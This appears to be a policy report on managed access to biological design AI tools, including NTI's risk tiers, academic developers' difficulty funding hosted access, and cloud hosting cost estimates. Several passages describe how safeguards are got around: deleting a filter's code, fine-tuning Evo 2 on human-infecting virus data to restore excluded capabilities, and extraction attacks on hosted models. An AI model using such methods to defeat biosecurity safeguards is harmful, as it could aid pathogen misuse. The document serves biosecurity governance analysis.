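# Managed access to biological design tools: why academic developers struggle to provide it

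## What biological design tools and managed access are

A biological design tool, sometimes called a "biological AI tool", is an AI model trained on biological data to predict the properties of proteins, genomes or other biological systems, or to design new ones. Researchers use these models to develop drugs and vaccines, engineer enzymes and work out what a mutation does. A minority of these tools could also help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. Managed access is one proposed way to address that problem. The developer gives users different degrees of access, depending on how risky the tool is and who the user is. This can range from requiring a sign-up form before download to keeping the model on its host's computers.

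### What the tools do

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. RFdiffusion, a model from the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, generates new protein structures to meet a requirement the user specifies, such as binding to a particular target or holding a catalytic site in position (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). With the original version, a second program then has to choose amino acids that will fold into the structure, and a laboratory has to make the protein and test whether it binds.

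Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, is roughly the DNA equivalent of a large language model. It was trained on about nine trillion base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) from all domains of life. It can estimate the effect of a mutation and generate new sequences on the scale of a million letters. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a small, well-known phage, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues note that the model's sequences reproduce the long-range organisation of real genomes poorly and that its viable phages stay close to known relatives.

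The capabilities that make these tools useful can also be misused. A tool that helps vaccine developers by predicting how deadly a new virus is, or how easily it spreads, could also help someone design a worse variant. This example comes from *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organisation that works on nuclear and biological security. An earlier NTI paper, *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024), warns that in the near term people could disguise a known toxin or pathogen component so that companies selling synthetic DNA fail to recognise it. Its longer-term concern is a tool that can design pathogens more virulent or transmissible than those likely to arise in nature.

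As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory then validated it. Some tools also raise far more concern than others. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* puts 13 of 57 leading tools in its top category of concern.

### Code, training data and weights

A developer can publish or withhold a model's code, training data and weights separately. The code sets out the model's architecture and how to train and run it. The training data are the sequences, structures or measurements used to train the model. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has both the weights and the code has the working model.

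A reviewer may be able to judge from the code alone whether a method is new, but the code makes no useful predictions until someone trains the model. A competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model, so withholding only the weights protects a model to the extent that training is expensive, and often it isn't. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) reports that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model with 130 million parameters (roughly, the count of its weights), took four weeks on eight graphics processors. It puts the cost at about $10,000, which a well-resourced group could easily afford. Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, would be much harder to replicate. The biggest training runs in biology cost millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding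 our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024.

AI coding agents may offer a cheaper way to copy a tool. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test of whether they can re-create a published tool when its developers have released only partial information. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI says it expects agents to get better at this, which would weaken any protection that relies on keeping a model closed.

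Open release means publishing a model's code and weights for anyone to download. It is permanent because every download is a complete copy, which people can keep and pass on even if the developer takes down the original page. Others can also build new models from these copies. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey came from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data for a particular task. Of those 253 models, 58 build on ESM-2, a single family of protein models. A developer who regretted a release like that would have to track down dozens of published derivatives as well as the private copies. Scientists like open release because it lets others build on their work without asking.

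Open release also lets users disable built-in safeguards. Some safeguards are software wrapped around the model, such as a filter that compares each design with known pathogens and blocks any match. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues point out that a user who has the code could remove such a filter by deleting a few lines. Moulange and colleagues report that deleting a single line disabled the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

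Other safeguards limit what the model learns. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, so this safeguard can't be removed by deleting a line of code. Researchers got around it by fine-tuning the model on data from 110 harmful human-infecting viruses. The resulting model had some ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, though Chan and colleagues call that ability modest. This kind of fine-tuning can be done on a private machine, where the developer could neither see it nor stop it. Chan and colleagues also describe attempts to "lock" weights so that fine-tuning works less well, but informed attackers still recovered part of the missing capability.

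### From open release to a hosted model

Many arrangements fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and they differ in how much the developer can still see and do once someone starts using the model.

A developer who releases a tool openly sees almost nothing about how it is used, perhaps only the number of downloads. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer will struggle to enforce it without knowing who the users are.

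With a gated download, the developer releases the weights only to people who register, meet some condition or sign a licence. Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models, lets developers demand a login, contact details and acceptance of a licence. Google DeepMind gates the weights of AlphaFold3, its protein structure model, by asking users to show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. Gating gives the developer a list of names, the power to turn applicants away, and a legal agreement to rely on if something goes wrong. But the developer can't oversee what happens after the download. The user can strip out a filter, fine-tune the model or pass it to someone else, and the developer will find out only by chance.

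A hosted model instead stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Users usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a request, such as a target protein, and receive a design. The host can log every request, spot a user who is sending an unusual number of them, screen inputs and outputs, and cut off a user's access. The host has the same controls with a web form, which users can fill in without programming. Users can also adapt some hosted models, because some APIs accept their data for fine-tuning and keep the resulting weights on the server. The company Together AI hosted Evo on such a service, where users logged in with an existing account and paid for the computing they used. Less commonly, users work with the weights inside a protected computing environment that prevents them from taking a copy.

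An API does not fully protect a model from being copied. Moulange and colleagues mention extraction attacks, in which someone reconstructs a model from its outputs to many queries, though the demonstrations they cite involve image and language models, not biological ones.

Developers can also combine these arrangements. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold3 through its servers but gives the weights only to the noncommercial users described above. The company EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and openly publishes a smaller version for academic research. Access to Google DeepMind's protein design model AlphaProteo is stricter and limited to select researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

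Managed access includes cloud-hosted APIs, which Moulange and colleagues call the archetypal way to control access, as well as gated downloads. The difference is large for a university laboratory, because someone has to pay for the computers behind an API for as long as people use it, while users of a gated download run the model on their own machines.

Managed access can begin with data, before a model exists. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus sequences, requires users to provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms before they can see the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping the most hazardous data in "trusted research environments", secure systems where approved people can train models and staff check what leaves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their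 training data. On that view, restricting access to rare data also restricts access to the model, provided the data aren't already public.

Few developers do any of this now. In Epoch AI's survey, about 58% of the models had open code for running them, 46% had open training data and 23% had open weights, while only 3.8% were available solely through an API. The figure for weights is probably too low, because Epoch AI's automated extraction recorded weights as open only where a paper explicitly said so. Even so, many developers seem to publish their code but not their weights. Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, so withholding weights shouldn't be read as caution about biosecurity.

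### NTI's four risk levels

Carter and Butchello's framework, which NTI published in January 2026, recommends tighter access for riskier tools. They sort tools into four levels by their "misuse-relevant capabilities", meaning abilities that would help someone cause harm. Features that raise a tool's level include training or validation on new experimental data that nobody else has, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and predictions that hold across many kinds of organism. For each level, they set out who may have the full model (code, data and weights) and who may use it through an API.

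| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Scores whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | All users | All users |
| 2, low | General model of diverse protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of adeno-associated virus, a common carrier for gene therapy, that evade existing immunity; unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
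| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with validation from new experiments on how variants function | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

Vetting, also called Know Your Customer, means finding out whether a person fits one of these descriptions. It ranges from confirming an email address and affiliation to checking project documents.

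From level 2 upwards, the requirements for API access match those for downloading the full model one level lower. For example, a scientist who wants to download the level 3 gene therapy model must show a reason for needing it, whereas one who wants to send it queries need only be identifiable and legitimate, the same standard as for downloading a level 2 tool. API access can have a lower standard because the host can keep checking users after admitting them, which is impossible once they have downloaded the model. If someone who lied to gain access as a gene therapist keeps asking about something else, the host can notice, then follow up or refuse to answer.

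Monitoring therefore partly replaces vetting, and Carter and Butchello's API column allows the looser check only "with appropriate oversight", which an API lacks if nobody reads its logs. The full-model column also restricts sharing. At level 2, the licence should allow users to share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 it should forbid sharing.

The framework doesn't require an API at any level. Developers can share a full copy of even a level 4 model with a user who can document a specific project. A developer who can't afford to host a model can therefore distribute copies instead, but must vet each user more strictly. Hosting the model allows lighter vetting, but the developer then has to run the computers and monitor how people use it.

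Assigning a tool to a level is the least precise part of the scheme. Carter and Butchello offer their guidance as a starting point and concede that many developers lack the expertise and resources for a proper risk assessment. Reasonable people could disagree about where to place Evo 2, for instance. It closely resembles the level 2 example, a general model that works across all domains of life, but laboratories have since produced viable phages from its designs, and experimental validation is one of the factors that should raise a tool's level. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels.

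### Who builds the tools

Epoch AI traced "the vast majority" of the publicly documented biology models to universities. Research institutes and companies came next. The leading language models, by contrast, come overwhelmingly from well-funded companies. Biological tools are generally much smaller, and a research group can train one on a modest budget.

This is the best current evidence on the academic share, but it is rough. Epoch AI could link only about 72% of the models to an organisation, and it warns against reading the results as precise counts. It also has little information on the tools that drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use, so the academic share of all such tools must be lower than the published figure, by an unknown amount. Among the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, for reasons such as heavy citation or a prominent developer, companies are much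 better represented than in the full set, though that group includes general-purpose language models, which raise the industry share.

The label "academic" can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes an older, smaller dataset in which a model counts as a collaboration between industry and academia when at least 30% of its authors come from each. The mix matters for access because an industry partner can host the model, as Together AI did with Evo, which it developed with the Arc Institute and Stanford University.

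## The argument that academic developers cannot provide managed access

Universities build most of the publicly documented tools, so a safeguard that university laboratories can't operate would leave out much of the field. In one of the early proposals, published in 2023, Moulange and colleagues listed 25 possible measures against misuse and picked out seven as particularly promising, including Know Your Customer checks and "structured access", which gives each user only as much of a model as their role requires. In the same passage, they warned that cloud hosting can cost more than smaller non-commercial developers can afford, and they called their proposals theoretical.

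Carter and colleagues then reported the funding problem in NTI's 2024 paper, based on interviews. In September 2025 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US nonprofit for researchers in that field, published a white paper on the subject. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) called cost the most significant barrier and concluded that managed access is not the most appropriate control for current tools. Four months later Carter and Butchello acknowledged the difficulty but still recommended managed access, and asked funders to help pay for it.

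### The premises

None of these authors sets out the argument in full. Pieced together from their papers, it goes like this:

1. A developer who puts a model behind an API has to pay for the computing that its users consume.
2. Someone has to build the API and keep it working.
3. Research grants pay for neither.
4. Vetting users takes staff time and judgement that laboratories don't have.
5. Nobody else will carry these costs.
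6. Therefore managed access is impractical for academic developers.

The host of an API must provide the computers that run the tool, and Carter and colleagues note that the cost can be prohibitive, particularly if people use the tool often. An openly released tool costs its developer almost nothing extra per user. An academic host could in principle charge users for the computing, as Together AI did when it hosted Evo on its service. But that would go against the wishes of one participant in Carter and Butchello's project, who wanted free or low-cost access for every legitimate user.

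Rivera adds the labour of building and maintaining the API. According to Carter and colleagues, people who develop these tools often lack the necessary skills, such as interface design and web development. But their paper also describes two cases in which developers of scientific software do manage to run a service. PathogenWatch, which analyses pathogen genomes, and Microreact, which visualises genomic and epidemiological data, are both open source, yet almost everyone uses them through web servers that the developers host. Users find this easier, and it helps them share results. Neither tool is a large generative model, and both may need far less computing, so they are better evidence about developers' skills than about computing costs.

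Carter and colleagues report that academic laboratories generally get little or no money to maintain a finished project, and that research funders rarely invest in access platforms. Open release avoids this problem because the tool can stay available after the money runs out and the staff move on. Rivera's claim that academics would "likely" not receive extra funding or staff to maintain an API is a prediction, not a finding.

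More grant money might not be enough. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, points to the incentives created by promotion and tenure committees. The author serves on such committees and recalls that they took years to start giving credit for open-source software. The author expects that most of them wouldn't see a managed-access release as a comparable contribution. If so, a junior researcher offered free hosting could still have a career reason to turn it down.

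Rivera argues that Know Your Customer checks would run into the same shortages of funds and people, and that tool developers aren't necessarily equipped to decide which applicants to trust. Carter and colleagues found little guidance to help developers set criteria for these decisions. Carter and Butchello think that even simple registration, which they suggest for level 2 tools, could be hard to maintain at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. Levels 3 and 4 would need additional resources and continuing support.

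Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, think universities are better placed than laboratories to vet users, because they already vet researchers when they hire them and when biosafety and ethics committees review their work. A scientist would apply for access through their own institution, which would confirm their identity and vouch for the project. The model's host would decide which institutions to trust. This would leave the developer with much less vetting to do, but Feldman and colleagues still expect the host to screen outputs, keep logs and look for suspicious patterns of use. Their scheme works only for hosted models, not open ones.

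The weakest premise is that nobody else will bear the costs. None of these sources claims this, and without it the argument shows only that laboratories need help. The closest support is Carter and colleagues' remark that research funders rarely invest in platforms, but that describes past behaviour. Most of the sources suggest someone who could bear the costs, such as governments, research funders or a shared platform. NTI's slides for the National Academies' April 2025 workshop, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), name two US government funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Companies may also take on some of the work. An interviewee for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) noted that a growing number offer biological design through web interfaces or APIs.

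Recommending that someone pay is not evidence that they will. In February 2026, Jaime Yassif, a co-author of NTI's 2024 paper, wrote that NTI would next work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access in practice.

The premises also support only a narrower conclusion, that *hosting* is impractical for many laboratories. Rivera defines managed access broadly, as control over who can use a tool and how, but the discussion of cost is mostly about APIs. A gated download involves neither an API nor a computing bill, so the premises have much less force against level 2, where Carter and Butchello would release the full model after checking an email address or phone number and an affiliation.

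### Four claims in one

Someone who calls managed access impractical may mean that it is costly, that nobody funds it, that a laboratory can't provide it alone, or that it is out of proportion to the risk. These claims are easily confused, but they call for different responses. A grant could solve a lack of funding, and a shared host might be able to provide managed access where a single laboratory can't. If managed access is out of proportion to the risk, it is a mistake even when it is funded.

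| Source | Costly? | Unfunded? | Impossible for a laboratory alone? | Out of proportion to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moulange and colleagues | Yes, it can be prohibitive for smaller non-commercial developers | They say developers will need financial support | Perhaps, without outside investment | No; they call structured access particularly promising |
| Carter and colleagues | Yes, especially for heavily used tools | Yes, particularly in academia | They don't go that far | No, though they want a clearer picture of the risks |
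| Rivera | Yes, the most significant barrier | Yes, probably | Yes, for most academic groups | Yes, for current tools |
| Carter and Butchello | Yes | Yes, for academic developers | Not for all developers | No, except for level 1 tools, which they would release openly |

The sources broadly agree that managed access is costly and that academics lack funding for it. They differ on whether a laboratory could provide it alone. Rivera's main text describes API hosting as cost-prohibitive for "most" academic groups, but the executive summary omits "most" and calls the cost prohibitive for "the academic groups that commonly develop BDTs" (biological design tools). Carter and Butchello write that some developers are willing and able to manage access even at levels 3 and 4, but do not say whether any of them work at universities.

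Only Rivera argues that managed access is out of proportion to the risk, because, in Rivera's view, nobody has yet clearly defined which capabilities of current tools are dangerous. Rivera adds that an API makes it harder for other scientists to fine-tune a model, build on it or review it. When Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold3 through a server, users could submit ten jobs a day and choose from a fixed set of small molecules. Critics complained in an open letter to the journal *Nature* that these limits prevented a proper evaluation. A better-designed API could solve some of these problems, since some hosts already let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, but reviewers who want to inspect the model itself would still need more access.

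Whether a tool is risky enough to justify managed access is a separate question from whether its developer can afford to provide it. If a government paid the full cost, managed access might still be more trouble than it is worth for a harmless tool. A laboratory might also be unable to afford managed access for a tool that is risky enough to need it. Even Rivera, the strongest critic of managed access in this group, doesn't treat cost as a reason to release such a tool openly, and instead recommends that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories provide infrastructure for hosting high-risk models.

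### How good the evidence is

The evidence is mostly interviews and expert judgement, and the four papers that agree here don't amount to four separate observations, because many of the same people were involved. Sarah Carter was the lead author of both NTI papers and one of the ten people whom Rivera thanks for informal interviews. Rivera contributed to the 2026 NTI project. Samuel Curtis, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Moulange, took part in NTI's 2024 project and spoke to Rivera. Tessa Alexanian, another co-author of the 2023 paper, took part in both NTI projects. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field.

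Carter and Butchello cite only NTI's 2024 paper as evidence of the burden on academic developers. That paper rests on more than 20 interviews and a workshop. It names 19 participants, eight of whom worked at universities or similar institutions, and not all of those eight build tools. Carter and Butchello also gathered six case studies of organisations that had introduced or considered managed access, but none of these was a university laboratory. Two were US national laboratories, and the others included a small foundation and an international collaboration.

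The four papers also don't estimate the cost of running a managed access service. Moulange and colleagues' $10,000 figure for RoseTTAFold is the cost of training the model, which is little guide to the cost of serving it to users for years. Rivera states that hosting would be cost-prohibitive but gives no figure or citation. Carter and Butchello mention hosting and legal fees but give no amounts.

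Interviews are still credible evidence of a funding gap, because academics know whether their grants cover a web service. Whether the cost of hosting is prohibitive depends on how it compares with their budgets, and nobody has supplied either number. Developers may avoid APIs because they can't afford to host them or because they prefer open release, so the low uptake of managed access doesn't settle the question.

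Researchers could collect better data. Several tools already offer both an API and a download, and Carter and colleagues proposed finding out how many people use each and why. Comparing those tools' usage logs with the hosts' computing bills would show what each user costs and how the total grows. Academic groups that run web servers could record the hours they spend building and repairing them. Researchers could also read the grant terms for a sample of tools and check how many of the hosted ones still work five years after their funding ended.

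A test of vetting could have laboratory staff, university compliance offices and professional screeners each review the same mix of genuine and fake applications. The comparison should measure how many hours each group spends, how many impostors it admits, and how often it turns away legitimate scientists from little-known institutions.

A funder would have to make an offer to find out whether anyone else will pay for managed access and whether payment would be enough. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders give low-cost or free hosting to developers who follow managed access procedures. A funder could add free vetting and see which laboratories accept. If most did, cost was probably the main obstacle. If most kept publishing their weights, the more likely obstacles would be tenure committees, scientific norms or the openness rules that Carter and Butchello say most journals impose,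 and a subsidy alone wouldn't change much.

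## What it costs to host a model behind an API

The papers that call hosting prohibitive give no figures for it. Cloud companies publish their prices, though, so anyone can make a rough estimate with a simple formula:

yearly cost = GPU-hours billed × price per hour + storage and data transfer + engineers' time

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that runs most AI models, and a GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a GPU at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year if the host keeps it on, even when nobody is using it. The yearly totals below are estimates that combine list prices from late 2026 with guesses about how many people would use a model and for how long.

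### From login to reply

Before a biologist can send a target protein to a hosted design model, the laboratory hosting it has to build a sign-up page, give each approved user an API key (a password for software) and be able to cancel that key. A small web server can handle sign-ups and keys cheaply. One processor core and a gibibyte of memory cost a little under $500 for a year of continuous running, at the rates in *Pricing as magical as our product*, the price list of the cloud company Modal. Deciding whom to approve costs more, because people have to do it.

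If every GPU is busy, the request waits in a queue, which the same server can hold. The laboratory doesn't have to write all of this itself. Hugging Face's *Machine Learning At Your Service* advertises hosting that adds GPUs when traffic rises, removes them when it falls, and records logs and performance. The laboratory still has to package its model to run on someone else's computers, which can be fiddly with research code. The chipmaker NVIDIA has already packaged Evo 2 and distributes it with its own API.

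The GPU then runs the model. This step makes up nearly all of the computing bill.

Next, the host may compare the output with known pathogens and toxins. If the check only compares sequences, the computing is cheap, since a minute on four ordinary processor cores would cost about a third of a cent at Modal's prices. Finding something to compare against is harder. Carter and colleagues suggest starting with the databases behind the Common Mechanism, a tool for screening DNA orders. They warn that a wider collection of dangerous structures or functions could help someone cause harm, and that scientists still can't reliably predict a protein's function from its sequence. The original RFdiffusion outputs only a structure, so its host would have to compare structures or first run the program that chooses the amino acids. Someone also has to review any outputs the check flags.

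The log records who asked for what. At one megabyte per job, 12,000 jobs would fill 12 gigabytes, and Modal stores one tebibyte (about 1,100 gigabytes) for free. But the standard settings don't suit managed access. Modal keeps logs for one day on its basic plan and 30 days on its $250-a-month plan, and only enterprise customers get audit logs. To notice a pattern that builds up over six months, a host has to write code that saves the records elsewhere. The host also has to keep them secure, since they may contain unpublished designs.

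Sending the reply costs almost nothing. Modal's basic plan includes a tebibyte of outgoing data each month, enough for about a million one-megabyte files.

### Memory and the choice of GPU

A GPU has to hold the model's weights in its own memory. Each parameter commonly takes up two bytes. At that size, a model with 40 billion parameters needs 80 gigabytes, while RoseTTAFold, with 130 million, needs about a quarter of a gigabyte.

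The GPU also needs memory to process the request. An H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes, and the weights of the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 would take up about all of it. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Support Matrix for Evo 2 NIM* therefore requires two H100s or one H200, which has 141 gigabytes. The size of the weights is approximate because NVIDIA's version stores some parts of the model at one byte per parameter and others at two or four. A smaller Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters, needs about 14 gigabytes for its weights and runs on a single L40S, a cheaper GPU with 48 gigabytes.

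Even two H100s don't have enough memory for the large model to read a long prompt all at once. NVIDIA's *Benchmarking with Evo 2 NIM* shows that on this setup the model reads the first 512 letters together, then the rest one at a time at about 26 letters a second, the same speed at which it writes. A prompt of 8,192 letters would therefore occupy both GPUs for about five minutes before the model wrote anything. Two H200s have enough memory for the model to read the whole prompt at once.

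### A small protein model on one GPU

RFdiffusion can serve as an example of a typical small model. DataRobot's *NVIDIA NIM Configuration* lists one L40S GPU as enough to run it. In November 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* priced an L40S at $1.09 an hour, or $9,548 for a full year.

If users send 1,000 five-minute jobs a month, the GPU runs for 1,000 hours a year and sits idle 89% of the time. The laboratory still pays $9,548, or $9.55 for each hour the GPU is in use.

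Pay-per-use hosting avoids most of this waste. The provider charges a higher hourly rate but stops charging when the GPU is idle. Runpod's pay-per-use rate for an L40S is $1.75 an hour and Modal's is $1.99, so 1,000 hours would cost $1,750 or $1,991. On Runpod, an always-on GPU is cheaper only if it is busy more than 62% of the time, or about 5,500 of these jobs a month. Few new academic tools are likely to be that popular, and some users would already have to wait for a GPU that busy.

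Pay-per-use doesn't remove idle time completely. Hugging Face's *Pricing* says the company charges for the time an endpoint (a hosted copy of a model) spends starting up as well as running. Poorly organised software can also leave a GPU idle. Some structure prediction tools, for instance, first search databases for relatives of the user's protein. Tamarind Bio, a company that hosts biological models, mentions searches that take 40 minutes. Ordinary processors can run the search, but if the host runs it on the GPU machine, a job with 15 cents' worth of GPU time costs more than a dollar.

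Modal also offers laboratories up to $10,000 in free computing credits. That would cover about five years of GPU time in this example, if the credits didn't expire first.

### A 40-billion-parameter genome model

Keeping the large Evo 2 on two H100s costs far more. At Runpod's $3.99 an hour for each GPU, that comes to $69,905 a year. One H200, at $5.29 an hour, costs $46,340 a year and is a little faster. The developers' instructions on PyPI's *Evo 2* page mention only "multiple H100 GPUs", so a laboratory that followed them would pay about 50% more than it needed to.

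With 1,000 hours of use, Runpod's pay-per-use rates lower the bill to $10,780 on two H100s or $6,990 on an H200. Modal charges $4.99 an hour for an H200, which is less than Runpod's always-on price, but it can interrupt jobs at that rate and charges three times as much for jobs it won't interrupt.

A single request is still cheap. An H200 would take just under three minutes to write 5,400 letters, roughly the length of the genome of the small phage that researchers used as their starting point. That would cost about 32 cents on Runpod. A million letters would take more than eight hours and cost about $59. Start-up adds more time and cost than it does for a small model, because the model and its software take up 110 gigabytes of disk space. At one gigabyte a second, loading them would take almost two minutes and add 21 cents.

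Large language models are far cheaper than Evo 2 per unit of output. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates a cost of $0.27 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, assuming that seven GPUs handle 136 requests together. A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory each time it writes a token, and requests handled together share that read. The comparison with Evo 2 is loose because the models and software differ, but the gap is roughly 200-fold. A laboratory with one user every half hour can't group requests this way, but a busy shared host could if it had more memory than two H100s provide.

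### The price depends on where and when a laboratory rents

A laboratory could easily get a much higher quote. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists an H100 at $6.88 an hour on Amazon's cloud and $3.99 on Runpod. The Google machine it lists has eight H100s and costs $88.49 an hour. Renting that machine for a year to run Evo 2, which needs only two of the GPUs, would cost about $775,000. Hosting might therefore be too expensive for a university that restricts its staff to one approved cloud provider, even if another university can afford it.

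GPU rental prices also change. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the hourly price of an H100 as $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. Hosting a large model was thus more than twice as expensive in 2023, when Moulange and colleagues warned about its cost, as in March 2026. But prices have stopped falling, and some have risen sharply. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and providers had no on-demand GPUs left to rent. IntuitionLabs found that Runpod raised its H100 price from $3.29 to $3.99 an hour between August and October 2026. For the two GPUs in the Evo 2 example, that adds $12,264 a year, an unexpected expense that is hard to absorb on a fixed laboratory budget.

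### Adding engineers and comparing with a grant

Engineers' time is the hardest cost to estimate. Y Combinator's *Tamarind Bio* page advertises jobs in San Francisco with salaries from $70,000 to $250,000, and most of the ranges start at $130,000 or more. Universities often pay less, but they also cover benefits. The table assumes that an engineer costs $150,000 a year and needs three months to package the model and build the login, output check and logging. That is a guess, and a laboratory starting with messy code could easily need six months. The table allows $600 for the web server, storage and data transfer, and leaves out software licences, user vetting and upkeep in later years.

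| Estimated first-year cost | Small protein model, one L40S | Evo 2, two H100s | Evo 2, one H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, always on | $9,548 | $69,905 | $46,340 |
| GPU, pay-per-use for 1,000 hours | $1,750 | $10,780 | $6,990 |
| Web server, storage and transfer | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Engineer for three months | $37,500 | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| **Total, always on** | **$47,648** | **$108,005** | **$84,440** |
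| **Total, pay-per-use** | **$39,850** | **$48,880** | **$45,090** |

The R01, the standard US government grant for an independent biomedical laboratory, has long allowed a simplified budget for requests of up to $250,000 a year in direct costs. The small model's pay-per-use total would take about 16% of that, but its GPU time alone would take less than 1%. Running Evo 2 continuously on two H100s would take 43% of a budget that mostly has to pay for people and experiments.

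A laboratory can't necessarily save the $37,500 by asking a graduate student to do the work. The student's time still costs money, and the student may not know how to build a secure web service.

### How use changes the bill

With pay-per-use hosting, twice as many jobs cost about twice as much. An always-on GPU costs the same however many jobs it runs, but the laboratory has to rent another when demand exceeds its capacity. If the small protein model attracted 100,000 five-minute jobs a month, it would need 100,000 GPU-hours a year. That would cost $175,000 with pay-per-use hosting, or about $115,000 with twelve always-on GPUs that were almost never idle. A popular small model can therefore cost more to host than a large one with few users.

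Job limits put a ceiling on the bill:

highest yearly GPU cost = users × jobs allowed per user × longest job in hours × price per hour

Tamarind Bio gives free users ten jobs a month. If 500 people used that whole allowance on the small model, with a five-minute limit per job, the GPU time would cost at most $8,750 a year. This maximum depends as much on the time limit as on the job limit. With the one-hour cap that Tamarind Bio sets on trial runs, it would rise to $105,000.

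Tight limits also make a tool less useful. Rivera reports that protein designers say they have to test many candidates in the laboratory to find one that works, so ten jobs a month may be too few. AlphaFold3's critics objected even to a limit of ten jobs a day. A host could give each new user a small allowance and raise it on request, but someone would have to answer the requests.

User fees could cover heavy use. The GPU time for a five-minute job on the small model costs about 15 cents, which few scientists would refuse to pay. Collecting 15 cents at a time is hardly worth the effort, so a laboratory would probably sell credits in advance or charge a subscription. On Bio Discovery, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, academic researchers get five free usage units a month, and paid plans cost $360, $972 or $4,284 a month. A university laboratory could copy this by charging companies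 and giving academics free access, but it would then have to run a small business.

Users can also rent the computer themselves. AWS Marketplace offers the open version of ESM3 with no software charge, and each user pays for their own machine by the hour. The developer has no GPU bill, however popular the model becomes. This would count as hosting a model whose weights aren't public only if users couldn't copy the weights off the machine.

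### Using a university's or a company's computers

A laboratory that expects steady use could buy its GPUs. IntuitionLabs puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, so buying two would cost roughly as much as renting two from Runpod for a year. An H100 that drew its maximum 700 watts all year would use about $920 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so IntuitionLabs's figure of $1,000 to $2,000 a month looks far too high for one GPU. The laboratory would also have to pay for the server that houses the GPUs, cooling and staff to maintain them.

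Many universities already have a shared GPU cluster that a laboratory may be able to use cheaply, which could bring the GPU part of the formula close to zero. But universities usually build these clusters for their own researchers, who submit work and wait their turn. Opening one to strangers over the internet raises security questions, and the cluster's managers may refuse. Even with permission, the laboratory would probably spend more on engineering.

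Commercial hosts can reduce both costs. Tamarind Bio will host a customer's own model, but only on its enterprise plan, which has no public price. The biotechnology company Ginkgo launched an API for its own protein model and public ones such as ESM-2 at about $0.18 per million tokens, or roughly 20 cents for predictions on 2,000 proteins. That was an introductory price in 2024, so it may not have covered Ginkgo's costs. According to Tech Brew's *This biotech company just rolled out a new API for synthetic biology*, Ginkgo wanted the API to become a marketplace for developers. It also needed a sustainable source of revenue after mass layoffs.

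A company can stop hosting a model when hosting it no longer suits the business. The Evo 2 developers still tell users on their page that they can run the model through an API hosted by NVIDIA, but NVIDIA's catalogue lists the 40-billion-parameter version only as a download, with no free or partner endpoint. Users of an open model can switch to their own copy, but users of a closed one would lose access until the developer found another host.

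### When computing is the main obstacle

For small models with moderate use, these estimates don't support Rivera's view that most academic groups couldn't afford the servers. On the assumptions above, GPU time for the small protein model would cost more than the $37,500 for engineering only above about 21,000 jobs a month. Rivera's point about labour is much stronger. Carter and colleagues' warning about heavily used tools also holds, unless the host limits use or charges fees.

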